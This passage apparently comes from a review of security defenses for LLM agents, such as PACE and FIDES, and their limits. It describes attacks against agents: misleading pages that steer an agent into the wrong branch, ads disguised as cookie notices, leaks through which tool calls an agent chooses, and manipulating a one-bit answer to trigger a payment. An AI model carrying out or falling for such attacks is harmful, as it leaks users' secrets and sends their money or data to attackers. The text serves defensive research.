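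The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model to operate the screen. Success within five attempts stayed between 65% and 68% on the same 60 tasks with three very different operating models. The planners tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the latest, so current ones would probably do better.

In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, a misleading page causes the second model to report something false, and the program takes a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. For example, an advertisement that resembles a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. Better planning will not remove this problem. Labels are of limited use because the same "click" call can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Checks with a second source of information or another model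 failed to stop some of these attacks, and stricter checks blocked more legitimate work.

### Checking sources without hiding them

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that untrusted text will reach the planner, for example in tool descriptions. Just before each call, PACE matches the arguments against values the agent has already encountered and builds a graph of where the arguments came from. It separately compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorized.

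Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Task completion fell by at most three percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to the check on effects, not to source tracking. The version they tested could restore a call that the source check had blocked, so their strongest proofs, which cover a stricter version, don't fully apply to it.

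PACE's low overhead comes partly from less complete tracking. It can recognize a secret after certain standard re-encodings, but not after a model has paraphrased or translated it. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this gap by treating everything the second model writes as untrusted if its input was untrusted, but their labels can then cover text that the untrusted input didn't influence.

### What labels miss

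An agent can reveal information through its choice of tool calls, even if no call contains secret data. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo and books a meeting with an outside lawyer only if the memo mentions a merger. The invitation may contain nothing secret, but anyone who sees it learns something about the memo.

FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the calls the agent made. Then

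if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

The guarantee covers what a given series of calls does, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of that series. Preventing such inferences would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

Untrusted text can influence an agent's actions even when the planner never sees it. To let an agent act on an email without exposing the planner to it, FIDES can restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may accept it. But if that bit determines whether a payment goes out, the email's author can trigger the payment by manipulating the isolated model's answer.

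Users have to decide when labels are not enough to settle a case. PFI lets them choose "Trust Always" for a source, which reduces alerts but creates a standing approval like those in coding agents. Exceptions may also be needed more often in practice than on AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that puts more emphasis on helpful instructions from third parties. Strictly separating planning from reading would block these instructions along with the harmful ones.

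A trusted label also doesn't make a decision right. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, so the model judged by the amounts, decided a large one was suspicious, and changed the password without breaking any policy. Even an accurate document can mislead an agent. A colleague's correct note about last year's auditor would have a trusted label, but if the auditor had since changed, an agent relying on the note would send this year's report to the wrong firm.

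### When a trusted fact goes out of date

Labels do not solve time-of-check problems, because a value's origin stays the same when it becomes outdated. In the plane-ticket example, a $500 fare from the airline's own system would still be labeled "trusted" after the price had risen to $700, so the purchase would pass every check on sources. PACE therefore checks freshness separately from provenance.

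The labels can become outdated too. FIDES attaches them when a tool reads the data, so a confidentiality label records who was allowed to read the data at that time. In Tallam's example of the analyst who leaves the deal team, the stored label would still list the analyst as a permitted reader, and FIDES could send them the summary unless the runtime first looked up the current readers.

Siu and colleagues argue that whether an action is secure depends partly on the state of the outside world and on which sources are currently authenticated. Both can change at every step, so they conclude that a system must verify security continuously. Provenance can make that easier by identifying what to verify. A runtime that records which page a fare came from can fetch that page again, or list the fare among the facts the airline must confirm in a commit-time check.
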